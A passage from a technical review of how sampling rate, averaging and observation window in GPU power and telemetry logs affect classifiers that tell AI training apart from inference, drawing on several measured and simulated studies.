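A<sub>h</sub> = (4P<sub>f</sub>/hπ) |sin(hπD)|,

where P<sub>f</sub> is half the difference between high and low power. If the power is high for 70% of the cycle, the first three amplitudes are about 1.03, 0.61 and 0.13 times P<sub>f</sub>. With a 0.8 Hz cadence and one reading per second, the second harmonic (1.6 Hz) and the third (2.4 Hz) both appear at 0.4 Hz. The log therefore mixes up the parts of the spectrum that describe the shape of the cycle, including how long each phase lasts.

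Measurements on real machines show the same effect at higher frequencies. On the supercomputer Frontier, *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* calculated power from the GPU's energy counter while switching the load on and off. A 10 Hz load produced a peak at 10 Hz, but a 250 Hz load, slightly too fast for the instrument to measure correctly, produced a peak at the wrong frequency and more noise across the rest of the spectrum.

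*Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) tested a processor that measures its power about 2,000 times a second and adds the values together. A load that alternated at close to that rate appeared as a slow drift between 225 and 285 watts. The true mean was about 255 watts, so in the worst case, a log that covered only one end of the drift would be wrong by 12%. An energy counter that sums separate samples can therefore alias too. The study still recommends the counter over the chip's individual readings, which arrive only about 25 times a second.

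### Averaging

Averaging shrinks an oscillation because the high parts of the cycle cancel the low parts. If a meter averages over τ seconds, the fraction of a swing at frequency f that survives is

|H(f)| = |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|.

The fraction is close to one when τ is much shorter than a cycle. It falls to zero when τ is a whole number of cycles, because the highs and lows then cancel. Between these zeros it rises again, but never above 1/(πfτ). For the GPU with a 400-watt swing at 0.8 Hz, the results are as follows.

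| Averaging time | Surviving share of the swing | Remaining swing | Surviving share of spectral power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 76% | 303 W | 57% |
| 1 s | 23% | 94 W | 5.5% |
| 10 s | at most 4% | at most 16 W | at most 0.16% |
| 60 s | at most 0.7% | at most 2.7 W | at most 0.004% |

The last two rows give upper limits because the exact result depends strongly on the oscillation's frequency. A ten-second average completely removes a 0.8 Hz oscillation, since it covers exactly eight cycles, but leaves almost 4% of one at 0.85 Hz, since it covers eight and a half. Real frequencies drift, so the upper limit is more useful than the exact result. The final column matters for detectors that search the spectrum for a peak. It is the square of the surviving share, because spectral power depends on the square of an oscillation's amplitude.

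Averaging shrinks a power swing, while sampling too slowly changes its apparent frequency. If a meter averages over one second but still reports 20 times a second, the swing stays at 0.8 Hz but shrinks to 94 watts, less than a quarter of its original size. Software could scale it back up, but that would also amplify any noise added after the averaging. If the meter reports its one-second averages only once a second, the swing is still 94 watts but appears at 0.2 Hz.

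A plain average before sampling, often recommended to prevent aliasing, only partly prevents it. When the averaging time equals the sampling interval, 64% of the amplitude of an oscillation at the Nyquist frequency survives, along with a declining share of faster oscillations. A sharper anti-alias filter removes more of the oscillations that would otherwise appear at a false frequency. This can be a disadvantage for detecting training, because the filter removes a cadence that would otherwise still appear in the log, though at the wrong frequency.

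The rack power supplies in Meta's cluster produce a power value every 100 milliseconds, take a running average over one second, and send a reading to the log every few seconds, so the log loses detail to both averaging and slow sampling. If the log records a value every three seconds, the averaging reduces a 0.8 Hz swing to 23% of its amplitude, and the slow sampling makes it appear as a 0.13 Hz swing with a 7.5-second cycle. Meta's engineers considered using this telemetry to trigger their smoothing software, but its time resolution was too low to start and stop the software when needed.

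Different averaging times can also create a false distinction between jobs. Wang and colleagues recorded fine-tuning with NVIDIA's instantaneous power reading, but recorded most of their 405 inference runs with a smoothed reading that weakens peaks shorter than a second. Both sets were sampled at a nominal interval of 100 milliseconds. A classifier trained on these recordings to separate fine-tuning from inference could succeed partly by detecting the smoothing, and would then do worse on a machine that records both the same way.

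### One instantaneous reading per interval

In the 0.8 Hz example, the one-minute averages all lie within a few watts of 500 W, so they show almost none of the variation in power.

Instantaneous readings taken once a minute can fall anywhere between 300 and 700 watts. The 60 readings from an hour would have a standard deviation of about 141 watts, the same as the original signal. A classifier could use this spread to distinguish the job from one that draws a steady 500 watts. However, the mean of the readings is less accurate, with a standard error of 18 watts if they fall at random points in the cycle.

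The order of the readings, however, contains no information about the cadence of the fast swings, so shuffling them would lose nothing about it. A job running at 0.8 iterations per second completes 48 iterations between readings. The model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which Kimpson and colleagues use for their simulations, randomly varies the length of each iteration by about 10%. Over 48 iterations, these variations add up to about 0.7 of a cycle (0.1 × √48), so each reading lands at an almost random point in the cycle. A job that alternates every second and one that alternates every ten seconds could therefore produce the same set of values.

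The spread is trustworthy only because of this randomness. With a perfectly regular cadence and logger, all the readings would be the same.

The distinction affects how researchers should imitate a slow log from a fast recording. They often use decimation, which keeps only every n-th sample. Keeping one reading in 600 from a 10 Hz recording imitates a logger that takes an instantaneous value once a minute, while averaging each block of 600 imitates a meter that reports minute means. A classifier that relies on the spread of power could do well on the decimated data and badly on the averages, even though both have the same sampling interval.

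### What remains in coarse data

Slow sampling has little effect on mean power if the window is long enough. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* concludes that sampling noise is unimportant for its efficiency estimates when the window covers at least several minutes. Its GB200 tests included a load that switched size every ten seconds.

Even a well-measured mean isn't always informative. Wang and colleagues found that larger models and larger batches raise a chip's power only until it approaches its limit, after which extra work makes the job take longer. Inference behaves similarly as simultaneous requests increase. A busy inference server and a training run can therefore both stay near the chip's maximum power, and their minute averages would look much alike. Coarse sampling also preserves information about memory use, but memory use depends partly on the run's settings.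 Some inference software reserves most of the chip's memory in advance, however many requests arrive.

Phases that last for minutes are often more useful. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* found that about 75% of jobs on Polaris used their GPUs for at most half their run time, often in irregular bursts. One-minute averages can show when a long burst begins and ends. A single average for the whole job can't distinguish a GPU that was heavily loaded half the time from one that was moderately loaded throughout.

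Checkpoints are close to the limit of what many production logs can show. Suppose that a job pauses for 20 seconds every five minutes and its power drops by 400 watts. If the pause falls within a single one-minute average, that average drops by 133 watts, which is easy to see against steady training. In five-minute averages, every value contains one pause and is 27 watts lower, so the pattern disappears. Jensen and colleagues found dips that recur every 22 seconds, which require readings less than 11 seconds apart. Polaris's five-second interval is short enough, but at the DCGM exporter's default of 30 seconds, the dips would appear to be about 82 seconds apart.

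Total run time can be measured at almost any sampling interval, and the scheduler usually records it anyway. It is of little use to a classifier that has to identify the job while it is still running.

### The effective number of independent samples

For slow signals, faster sampling adds many rows but little information. A chip's temperature is almost the same now as it was a tenth of a second ago, so the second reading mostly repeats the first. The effective number of independent samples expresses this. It is the number of unrelated readings that would estimate the signal's mean as precisely as the actual, related ones do. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is ρ and fades steadily with time, then for a long window

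N<sub>eff</sub> ≈ N (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), with ρ = e<sup>−Δt/t<sub>c</sub></sup>.

Here t<sub>c</sub> is the correlation time, after which the correlation has fallen to about 37%. The table is for a one-hour window of a temperature signal with an assumed correlation time of one minute.

| Sampling interval | Readings in one hour | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 12 | 11.8 |
| 60 s | 60 | 27.7 |
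| 10 s | 360 | 29.9 |
| 1 s | 3,600 | 30.0 |

Sampling every second instead of every minute produces 60 times as much data but raises the effective number by only 8%. The effective number is limited to roughly T/(2t<sub>c</sub>), where T is the length of the window, so learning more about a slow signal requires a longer window. Two hours of one-minute readings have an effective number of about 55, far more than one hour can provide at any sampling rate.

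The formula applies to the mean of a signal that varies irregularly. It does not describe how well a log captures a repeating pattern, which requires readings close enough together to satisfy the Nyquist limit. Extra readings can also reduce random sensor error, even when the temperature has barely changed. A logger could read power ten times a second and temperature once a minute without losing much information about either.

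Readings from different chips in the same job are also partly redundant. On Polaris, GPU use was consistent enough across a job's nodes that *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* suggests sampling only one node to guide power settings. If the readings from each pair of k chips have correlation r, the effective number of independent chips is k/[1 + (k − 1)r]. With a correlation of 0.9, eight chips count as about 1.1 independent ones.

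## Measured effects of the sampling rate

A direct test of the sampling rate would record jobs at a high rate, downsample the recordings to several lower rates, and retrain and test the classifier at each rate, keeping the jobs and window length the same. The few researchers who have done this used very fast current probes, simulated meters or CPU metrics rather than the GPU telemetry that production systems log.

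### Above 38,000 samples per second

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the effect of sampling rate using their 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by a single NVIDIA H200. They recorded with a Rogowski coil, a loop that responds to changes in current, at a nominal 10 MHz. They chose that rate because a trial recording at 100 MHz had shown little signal above 1 MHz. They then evaluated the traces at nine rates, each half the one before. Their classifier, a pair of random forests, first labels a job as AI work or not, and then as training or inference.

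| Samples per second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 4,883,000 | 97.0% | 0.961 |
| 2,441,000 | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1,221,000 | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 305,000 | 96.1% | 0.948 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

A 256-fold reduction in the rate lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The largest loss, 4.5 points, occurs one step earlier, at 76,000 samples per second, and accuracy partly recovers when the rate halves again. The slower recording contains no information that the faster one lacks, so the recovery may be due to chance. Each figure is an average over four ways of dividing the data and two random seeds, but the collection covers only 17 language models, with 40 recordings each. The 2.5-point difference between the two lowest rates amounts to about 23 recordings, so errors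 on a single model could produce it.

Aliasing is another possibility, since Gargiulo and Kulp do not say whether they filtered the traces before thinning them. They found a 500 kHz tone when the chip was idle. Without a filter, it would appear near 34 kHz at 76,000 samples per second and near 4 kHz at 38,000, so the two slowest versions of a recording could contain different false signals.

The classifier loses little performance at lower sampling rates because most of its 30 features remain available. Fourteen of them measure the share of spectral power in one frequency band each. At the lowest rate, the Nyquist frequency is 19 kHz, so the top six bands are lost, but they contain little of the spectral power.

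Another eight features describe the envelope, which is the strength of the current in successive two-millisecond frames. Even at the lowest sampling rate, each frame contains about 76 samples, enough to measure the current's strength well. The envelope lets the classifier detect rhythms below the probe's 34 Hz limit, such as a one-second cycle. The fast ripple in the current weakens during each optimiser update and strengthens afterwards, so the envelope repeats once per iteration. An envelope cannot be calculated from a 1 Hz power log because the log does not contain the fast ripple.

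The result can't be extended to ordinary telemetry, because even the lowest rate tested is 38,000 times faster than one reading per second. The phases of training differ most below 200 Hz, and capturing those frequencies takes at least 400 samples per second, so the sampling rate would have to fall another 95-fold before the most useful part of the spectrum began to disappear. Below 68 samples per second, the Nyquist frequency falls under 34 Hz, the probe's lower limit. Properly filtered recordings at 1 Hz would therefore contain almost nothing but noise, whatever the chip was doing. Testing such low rates requires a sensor that also measures steady current.

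The workloads were also unusually easy to sample. Each program ran in a continuous loop, whereas a real server waits for requests and a real training job sometimes stops to save its state. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update. The inference programs processed prompts at the same batch size as training but, unlike a real server, never generated text token by token.

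In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) measured the current of a rack of 36 CPU nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory 120 times per second, a rate between those of these recordings and ordinary telemetry. When one program ran at a time, their random forest recognised six of ten programs with an F1 above 0.85. It did poorly on programs whose current was nearly constant, and recognised only 3% of the samples from one of them, CG. Copos and Peisert thought that sampling above 120 Hz might improve the results, especially for short programs, but they tested no other rate. Gargiulo and Kulp's nearly flat results begin at a rate 300 times higher, so they are not evidence for or against this.

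### From 20 Hz to 0.5 Hz

The main evidence for sampling rates nearest the iteration cadence comes from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues generated 300-second power traces for a datacentre in which one large training run uses 90% of the AI power and smaller training jobs use the rest. For each meter setting, they tested 200 traces with the large run and 200 with inference in its place, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

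The detector looks only for the iteration cadence. It subtracts the mean power, cuts the trace into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates the spectrum of each frame. It then searches for a peak that persists from frame to frame, allowing it to drift slowly. The search covers 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, slightly wider than the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz range of the simulated cadences.

The table gives the results for a meter that takes instantaneous readings. The third column gives the share of cadences that appear within the search range, at either their true frequency or a false one. It follows from the aliasing formula and is not one of Kimpson and colleagues' results.

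| Sampling rate | Nyquist frequency | Cadences that appear in the search range | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10 or 5 Hz | 10, 5 or 2.5 Hz | 100% | near 1.0 |
| 2 Hz | 1 Hz | 100% | near 1.0 |
| 1 Hz | 0.5 Hz | 40% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 Hz | 0.25 Hz | 0% | chance |

At a sampling rate of 2 Hz, half the cadences are above the Nyquist frequency of 1 Hz, but the detector still detects almost all of them. A cadence of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz, and one of 1.5 Hz appears at 0.5 Hz. These false frequencies are also within the search range, so the detector can find the peak even though it isn't at the true cadence.

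Sampling at 2 Hz works in the simulation only because the simulated meter has no anti-alias filter. For the slower rates, the simulation picks values from a power trace with 20 points per second. A meter with a sharp filter would remove everything above 1 Hz before sampling at 2 Hz, and about half the training runs would lose their peak. To preserve the whole search range up to 1.7 Hz, such a meter would have to sample at 3.4 Hz, twice the highest frequency in the range. A buyer who specified "at least 2 Hz" and received a well-filtered meter could therefore get a much worse detector than the simulated one.

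When sampled at 1 Hz, a cadence of frequency f appears at |f − 1| Hz. Cadences from 0.5 to 0.7 Hz and from 1.3 to 1.5 Hz stay within the detector's search range, but those in between appear below 0.3 Hz, outside it. The detection rate of 0.33 is close to the 40% of cadences that remain in range, so much of the failure at 1 Hz probably comes from the detector's search range. The readings may still contain a regular pattern at the false frequency, which a different detector could use.

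At a sampling rate of 0.5 Hz, the Nyquist frequency is 0.25 Hz, which is below the bottom of the search range. The program therefore has no frequencies to search and gives any power trace a score of zero.

The test changes the frame length as well as the sampling rate, because the detector needs at least 64 readings per frame. Frames lengthen to 32 seconds at 2 Hz and 64 seconds at 1 Hz. At 1 Hz, the detector therefore has eight frames from a 300-second trace, instead of 36, in which to find a persistent peak. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how well a near-optimal detector could do with the 20 Hz readings, but not with the slower ones, so it is unclear how much a better method could improve the results at 1 Hz.

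Averaging has a similarly sharp effect. At 20 readings per second, the detection rate is 0.94 when each reading is a half-second average and 0.32 when it is a one-second average. A one-second average completely removes a 1 Hz cadence, which is in the middle of the simulated range, and leaves 64% of the amplitude at 0.5 Hz and 21% at 1.5 Hz.

Part of this loss, too, may come from the detector. It compares the power at each frequency with the median across its search range, and averaging distorts that comparison. If the power of an inference service fluctuated equally at all frequencies in the range, a one-second average would make the fluctuations at 0.3 Hz about 16 times as strong as the median, because averaging suppresses the faster ones. Inference traces would then score higher, so the alarm threshold would have to rise. A detector that corrected for the known effect of averaging could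 probably do better if the meter's own noise was small. Kimpson and colleagues did not test such a correction.

Gapless, consecutive half-second averages still work, so a meter doesn't have to take instantaneous readings. The sampling and averaging limits stayed the same when Kimpson and colleagues removed the smaller jobs from the simulation, although individual detection rates changed by up to 0.09.

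All of these traces are synthetic. The training power model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model and have not checked it against measured power. The 2 Hz limit also depends on how often the jobs are assumed to repeat. For example, sampling at 1 Hz would easily capture a run with one iteration every ten seconds, if the detector searched low enough frequencies. A job that repeated three times a second would need a sampling rate above 6 Hz to appear at its true frequency.

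Measurements from real GPUs do lose detail over the same range of rates. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of how fully a cluster uses its GPUs, compared readings taken every 100 milliseconds, every second and every ten seconds. It recorded the use of the chip's processing units and the traffic over NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs. Its graphs show that the slower readings missed deep drops in activity and short bursts of traffic, which could make a chip seem busier than it was. The study's goal was to fit extra work into those idle moments. It did not try to classify jobs, and a classifier may not need the lost detail.

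### At 1 Hz and below

In *Decode the Workload*, Mohammed, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested slower sampling rates on jobs run on CPUs instead of GPUs. On a five-node test cluster at the Jefferson Lab in Virginia, they recorded once per second how each CPU thread divided its time between running programs, doing system work and waiting for storage. The jobs included a nuclear physics calculation, a parallel program and two artificial jobs, one that wrote files efficiently and one that did so inefficiently. Threads without a job formed another class.

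Mohammed and colleagues used windows of about 100 seconds, to match the period of the slowest strong rhythm in these recordings. They then varied the number of readings in each window. At each sampling interval, they applied principal component analysis, which reduces many related numbers to a few, and measured how well the different jobs separated.

Their measure was the silhouette score. For one recording, let a be its average distance from other recordings of the same kind of job, and b its average distance from those of the nearest other kind. The score is

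s = (b − a)/max(a, b).

A value near 1 means the groups are well separated, while a value near 0 means they overlap. Mohammed and colleagues calculated the average score on 30 random samples of recordings at each interval and found that it rose with the sampling rate, up to their maximum of 1 Hz. They show this only as a graph, without stating the values or listing the slower rates. The scores they do print, from 0.67 to 0.75, are for three neural networks that all use 1 Hz data.

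This is useful evidence that sampling slower than 1 Hz can make jobs look more alike, but it doesn't measure how many more errors a classifier would make. A classifier can separate groups with a low silhouette score if the boundary between them is clear but irregular. The score also depends on how distances are calculated. Comparing recordings reading by reading makes two runs of the same job look different if one is half a cycle behind the other. A classifier that used the spectrum or the variance would be largely unaffected by that delay.

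*Analyzing Performance Properties Collected by the PerSyst Scalable HPC Monitoring Tool* (2020) examined a system that collected performance data every ten minutes. It concluded that this was too sparse for advanced analysis, because many runs were too short to produce more than a few data points, and recommended an interval of 30 seconds or less. At 30 seconds, a 20-minute job would have 40 readings instead of two. The recommendation is a judgement based on job length, and the study did not compare classifiers at the two intervals.

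### Whether decimation can replace slow recording

Recording the same jobs separately at every rate would take a lot of machine time, and no two runs are exactly alike. Decimation avoids both problems by thinning one recording to get all the lower rates. But the test is fair only if the thinned recording resembles what a slow logger would have produced.

Gwinn, Matties and Rubin (2022), in *Configuration and Collection Factors for Side-Channel Disassembly*, tested whether thinning a recording gives the same classification accuracy as recording directly at the lower rate. They used a small microcontroller, a very different system from a supercomputer. They measured its power consumption and trained a neural network to recognise which instruction it was executing in each clock cycle. They thinned recordings from a billion samples per second to rates between 5 and 500 million, and also recorded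 directly at some of the lower rates with an oscilloscope. Accuracy was largely the same for the thinned and the direct recordings.

Oddly, results varied most from trial to trial at 20 and 50 million samples per second and were more consistent at the lower rates of 5 and 10 million. Gwinn and colleagues suspect that at certain rates the samples repeatedly miss important parts of the signal. They recommend using thinned data to find interesting rates quickly, then confirming the results with direct recordings.

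A slower oscilloscope setting is relatively easy to imitate, because it mostly means taking fewer samples of the same electrical signal. A slow telemetry system may also average the signal. Averaging blocks of readings imitates this, but only roughly if the original recording has gaps between measurements, as the MIT power readings do.

Keeping every tenth reading from a 10 Hz recording can produce ten different 1 Hz series, depending on which reading comes first. A researcher could use all ten to measure how much the result depends on the starting reading, but all ten would have to go in either the training data or the test data. Real loggers also drift and occasionally miss a reading, and a regular thinned series lacks these faults. Adding realistic timing errors before training would make the test harder and more useful.

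The classifier also has to be retrained at each sampling rate, as in Gargiulo and Kulp's comparison. Otherwise the test would show whether an operator could change the logger's sampling rate without retraining the classifier, not how the rate affects classification.

### One power channel and nine signals at 1 Hz

Kimpson and colleagues' detector misses about two thirds of the simulated training runs when it receives one power reading per second. Rahman and Tajdari also collected one reading per second, but from nine signals on each GPU, and their classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. The extra signals may make up for the slow sampling. A job's memory use hardly changes from second to second, so a 1 Hz log records it well, but much of the information in a single power signal may lie in oscillations too fast for the log to capture.

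The design of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier supports this explanation for one part of the task, separating AI jobs from other jobs. The two-step version they recommend for practical use relies heavily for this on levels that slow sampling still captures, such as peak memory use and sustained power draw.

To separate training from inference, however, the classifier discards the absolute levels and uses changes over time, including correlations between successive readings and repeating patterns in power. In a 30-second window with one reading per second, the spectrum can represent cycles of two to 30 seconds. Some training jobs may have had cycles in this range, and others may have paused or changed their memory use. Slow sampling therefore doesn't remove all the useful changes over time. The 98.2% figure appears to come from a single random forest with all 166 features, so it doesn't show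 how accurate the second step is without the levels.

Kimpson and colleagues' simulation gives a stronger reason to doubt that the number of signals is the whole explanation. Their model's settings imply that the large training run averages about 90% of its peak power, and the inference that replaces it about 50%. Average power alone would therefore separate nearly all the simulated traces, even with one-minute averages. The detector fails at 1 Hz partly because it subtracts the mean, which removes this difference.

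Ignoring mean power is sensible at a real facility, where a busy inference service may use as much power as a training run. But the detection rate of 0.33 therefore applies only to a search for one rhythm. A classifier that also used mean power, its variation and slower patterns could perform better with the same 1 Hz channel.

The two experiments also differ in other ways. Kimpson and colleagues measure the combined power of many jobs, while Rahman and Tajdari observe each chip separately. The false-alarm rate is 1% for the simulated meter and 3.1% for the GPU classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's random forest learns from labelled examples of training and other work, whereas the cadence detector applies a fixed rule and uses simulated inference only to set its threshold.

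For a more direct comparison, a researcher could use Rahman and Tajdari's recordings to train the same classifier on all nine signals, then on power alone, and then on power with its absolute levels removed. If accuracy stayed high with power alone, the other signals would be unnecessary at 1 Hz. If accuracy fell sharply only after the levels were removed, that would suggest that average power had made up for the missing rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari report no power-only test, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

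### The range without measurements

No study appears to have measured how the sampling rate affects the classification of real GPU jobs at rates below 38,000 samples per second. This includes all the rates in the production logs described earlier, from ten readings per second to one per minute. Accuracy figures exist for individual rates within that range, but they come from different tasks.

Rahman and Tajdari list other sampling rates as a subject for future work. Weiss and colleagues came closest to testing them, using the MIT recordings, but they averaged over whole jobs. Each average therefore covered more time in longer jobs, so the results mix many different rates.

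The full MIT recordings could fill much of the gap. A ten-minute window would hold about 6,000 readings at 10 Hz, 600 at 1 Hz, 60 at one every ten seconds and ten at one per minute. A researcher could train a classifier at each rate, keeping the window length fixed and all recordings from one job in the same data split, and compare results from instantaneous readings and averages. The labelled jobs all train neural networks, so these tests would measure only how well the classifier tells networks apart. Testing whether it can separate training from inference would require recordings of both, preferably from jobs that use many GPUs and therefore have a clear iteration cadence.

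The built-in power sensors of many recent NVIDIA chips cannot measure at rates above 10 Hz. An external sensor that measured both steady current and changes up to several kilohertz could cover the missing range in a single recording. Researchers could then downsample the same traces from thousands of samples per second to one per second and find the rate at which classification accuracy starts to fall.

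## Measured effects of the observation window

For their 2022 challenge, which covers 26 networks, Tang and colleagues cut one-minute samples of 540 readings from the MIT recordings. They took these from the first minute, the middle minute, and five sets of minutes drawn at random. All the samples have the same length and sampling rate, so the results show how much the position of the window matters.

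| Classifier | First minute | Middle minute | Random minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, covariances | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest, principal components | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| Support vector machine, covariances | 67.2% | 73.2% | 70.6–71.7% |
| Support vector machine, principal components | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| LSTM, raw readings | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% (one set) |

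A support vector machine separates classes by drawing boundaries between them, and an LSTM is a neural network that processes readings in order.

The best of these classifiers, the random forest on covariances, makes 2.6 times as many errors on the first minute as on the middle one. Its accuracy differs by less than one percentage point across the five random sets, so the 11-point gap between the first and middle minutes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The first-minute set contains about 2.6% more series than the middle one, but these would account for less than three points of the gap even if the forest misclassified all of them. A lack of start-up data in training doesn't explain the gap either, because each version of the forest was trained on windows from the same position as its test windows.

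Tang and colleagues suggest that the first minute contains little information about the network because jobs spend it loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every network. The exception is the support vector machine on principal components, which does best on the first minute. This may be because its input keeps the readings in order. The hundredth reading of a first-minute window always comes at the same time after launch, whereas in a random window it could fall anywhere in an iteration. Covariances don't depend on the order of the readings, so this alignment doesn't improve them.

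A live monitor also couldn't achieve the 93% figure, because nobody knows where the middle of a job is until it ends. Results from random minutes are a better guide to what a monitor could achieve on a running job.

### Start-up in large training jobs

The MIT jobs were small, and larger jobs take much longer to start. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) measured start-up times at ByteDance, using a week of records from one cluster with more than 28,000 jobs. Jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took six or seven minutes from submission to the start of training, and some took 15 minutes or more.

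Part of that time is spent in the queue, before the job has any GPUs. Once it has them, each node loads a container image, a package with the program and most of its software, in 20 to 40 seconds. It then spends 100 to 300 seconds installing further software and running health checks, and another 100 to 200 seconds setting up the model and loading any saved state. These typical ranges add up to roughly four to nine minutes in which the job holds its GPUs but doesn't train. A 60-second window from the beginning of such a job would show only image loading and software installation.

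Start-up times also vary a lot between jobs. Li and colleagues describe a language model on 11,520 GPUs that took 3 minutes and 13 seconds to load its checkpoint. A multimodal model on 384 machines took more than ten minutes to load its checkpoint and over five more to set up its data loader. Skipping the first five minutes of telemetry would therefore be enough for the language model but not for the multimodal one.

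Large jobs also go through start-up repeatedly. Most jobs with more than 100 GPUs started between two and eight times, because of faults, debugging or changed settings. One job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full start-ups in 21 hours. If each took six minutes, a window drawn at random from that job would have about a one in eight chance of landing in start-up.

Training is particularly hard to distinguish from inference in start-up windows, because both load software and then copy a model into GPU memory while the chips do little computing. The way memory fills up might still help a classifier, since training usually needs room for more than the model itself. But a monitor that must classify jobs at this stage should probably have "not yet known" as an option.

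### Windows from 5 to 120 seconds

Rahman and Tajdari provide the most useful measurements of the effects of window length. They made 1,404 runs, of which 867 trained a model, 352 performed inference and 185 did other work, such as scientific computing, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. The runs used nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop card with 6 GB of memory to the B200 with 192 GB. Software recorded nine signals through NVML once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer.

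The classifier, a random forest with 400 trees, labels each window as training or not. It was tested with five-fold cross-validation grouped by run, at nine window lengths between 5 and 120 seconds.

| Window | Readings per signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 | 98.15% |
| 10 s | 10 | 98.81% |
| 15 to 120 s | 15 to 120 | 98.2–99.0% |
| of which 30 s | 30 | 98.21% |

Accuracy barely changes with window length. The 30-second windows scored 0.6 points lower than the 10-second ones, although they contain three times as much data, and the uncertainty on the 30-second figure is ±0.84 points. Any real gain from longer windows is therefore too small to detect in these results. Class imbalance also has little effect on the accuracy figures, since the published precision and recall imply that only a little over half of the 30-second windows came from training jobs.

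The result for five seconds is surprising because so few of the classifier's features are meaningful at that length. Each window contains 45 numbers, five readings from each of nine signals, which the software turns into 166 features. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, 13 for each signal, including the mean, the standard deviation and several percentiles. With only five readings per signal, these statistics largely repeat each other, and those that describe the shape of the distribution are very unreliable.

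Other features are impossible to calculate. The classifier uses the autocorrelation of three signals, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 readings earlier. In a five-reading window, no two readings are five or more steps apart, so nine of the 15 autocorrelation features are unavailable. Apart from the mean, the spectrum of power contains only two frequencies, 0.2 and 0.4 Hz. Another feature, the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds, requires a record six times as long as the window.

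Since the classifier still scores 98.15%, it must get most of its information from levels and from changes over a second or two. This fits with Rahman and Tajdari's finding that accuracy often fell below 50% when they trained on data from a single consumer card and tested on datacentre cards. A classifier that depended on absolute power and memory use would fail this way, because those values differ so much between a laptop card and a B200. When they trained on eight types of GPU and tested on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4% on ordinary workloads.

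Levels are quick to measure, but they may identify the program instead of the activity. The folds keep each run intact but allow different runs of the same program to appear in both the training and test data. The 162 workloads averaged almost nine runs each, so the training data would usually have included other runs of the workload being tested. Five seconds of memory use could be enough to match a run to a familiar program and so give it the right label. Recognising training as an activity in an unfamiliar program could take longer.

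Rahman and Tajdari held out one ordinary workload at a time, trained the classifier on the rest, and still got an average accuracy of 97.6%. This is good evidence that the classifier doesn't merely memorise programs. But they don't report how that accuracy changes with window length, which an operator facing new programs would want to know.

The runs were also short. They took about 65 hours in total and averaged just under three minutes each, less than the start-up time of a large job at ByteDance. A 120-second window would cover most of a typical run, and shorter runs could not fill it. The experiments therefore show that a few seconds of a small, busy job are usually enough, but not how often five seconds would suffice at an arbitrary moment in a training run that lasts for weeks, with its restarts, checkpoints and evaluation pauses.

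All the windows have one reading per second, so longer windows also contain more readings, and the results can't separate the two effects. Taking fifty readings over five seconds instead of five might have improved classification, or it might have added only repeated values from slow sensors.

In an earlier experiment with a single power signal, window length made little difference either. Copos and Peisert divided recordings of their CPU rack's current into short windows and gave the classifier several consecutive windows. Groups of four two-second windows worked best, so each label was based on eight seconds of data, or 960 readings at 120 Hz. Other window and group sizes changed the results only slightly, and overlapping the groups did not improve them significantly. However, they dropped all recordings shorter than 32 seconds, which removed two of their 12 programs. The remaining 10 were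 benchmarks, which tend to repeat the same calculation. A job that moves through distinct phases would probably be more sensitive to window length.

### When a window contains a recurring event

A short window works if the signal that identifies the job is always present. If the signal is an occasional event, such as a pause to exchange results, the window has to be long enough to catch one, and the chance of catching one is easy to calculate.

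Suppose that an event lasts d seconds and begins every P seconds, and that a window of T seconds opens at a random moment. For the window to contain a complete event, the event must begin after the window opens and at least d seconds before it closes. That leaves a span of T − d seconds in which the event can begin. Since one event begins in every P seconds, the probability is

p = min(1, (T − d)/P), for T ≥ d.

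The probability that the window contains a complete event is zero if the window is shorter than the event. It reaches one when the window length T equals P + d and stays there for longer windows.

For example, a job might pause for 0.4 seconds every 12 seconds. A five-second window contains a complete pause with probability 4.6/12, or 38%. A ten-second window contains one 80% of the time, and a 15-second window always does, because any window of at least 12.4 seconds must include a complete pause. The table adds two less frequent events. Jensen and colleagues found the 22-second interval in a production trace, but the two-second duration is assumed. The last row is the checkpoint example from earlier.

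| Event | 5 s | 15 s | 30 s | 60 s | 120 s | Certain from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s every 12 s | 38% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.4 s |
| 2 s every 22 s | 14% | 59% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24 s |
| 20 s every 5 min | 0% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 33% | 320 s |

A classifier that relied on checkpoints would need windows longer than five minutes, well beyond the range that Rahman and Tajdari tested. Their flat accuracy curve suggests that their classifier did not need such events. If training had differed from inference only during a pause every 12 seconds, accuracy would have risen steeply as the window grew from 5 to 15 seconds.

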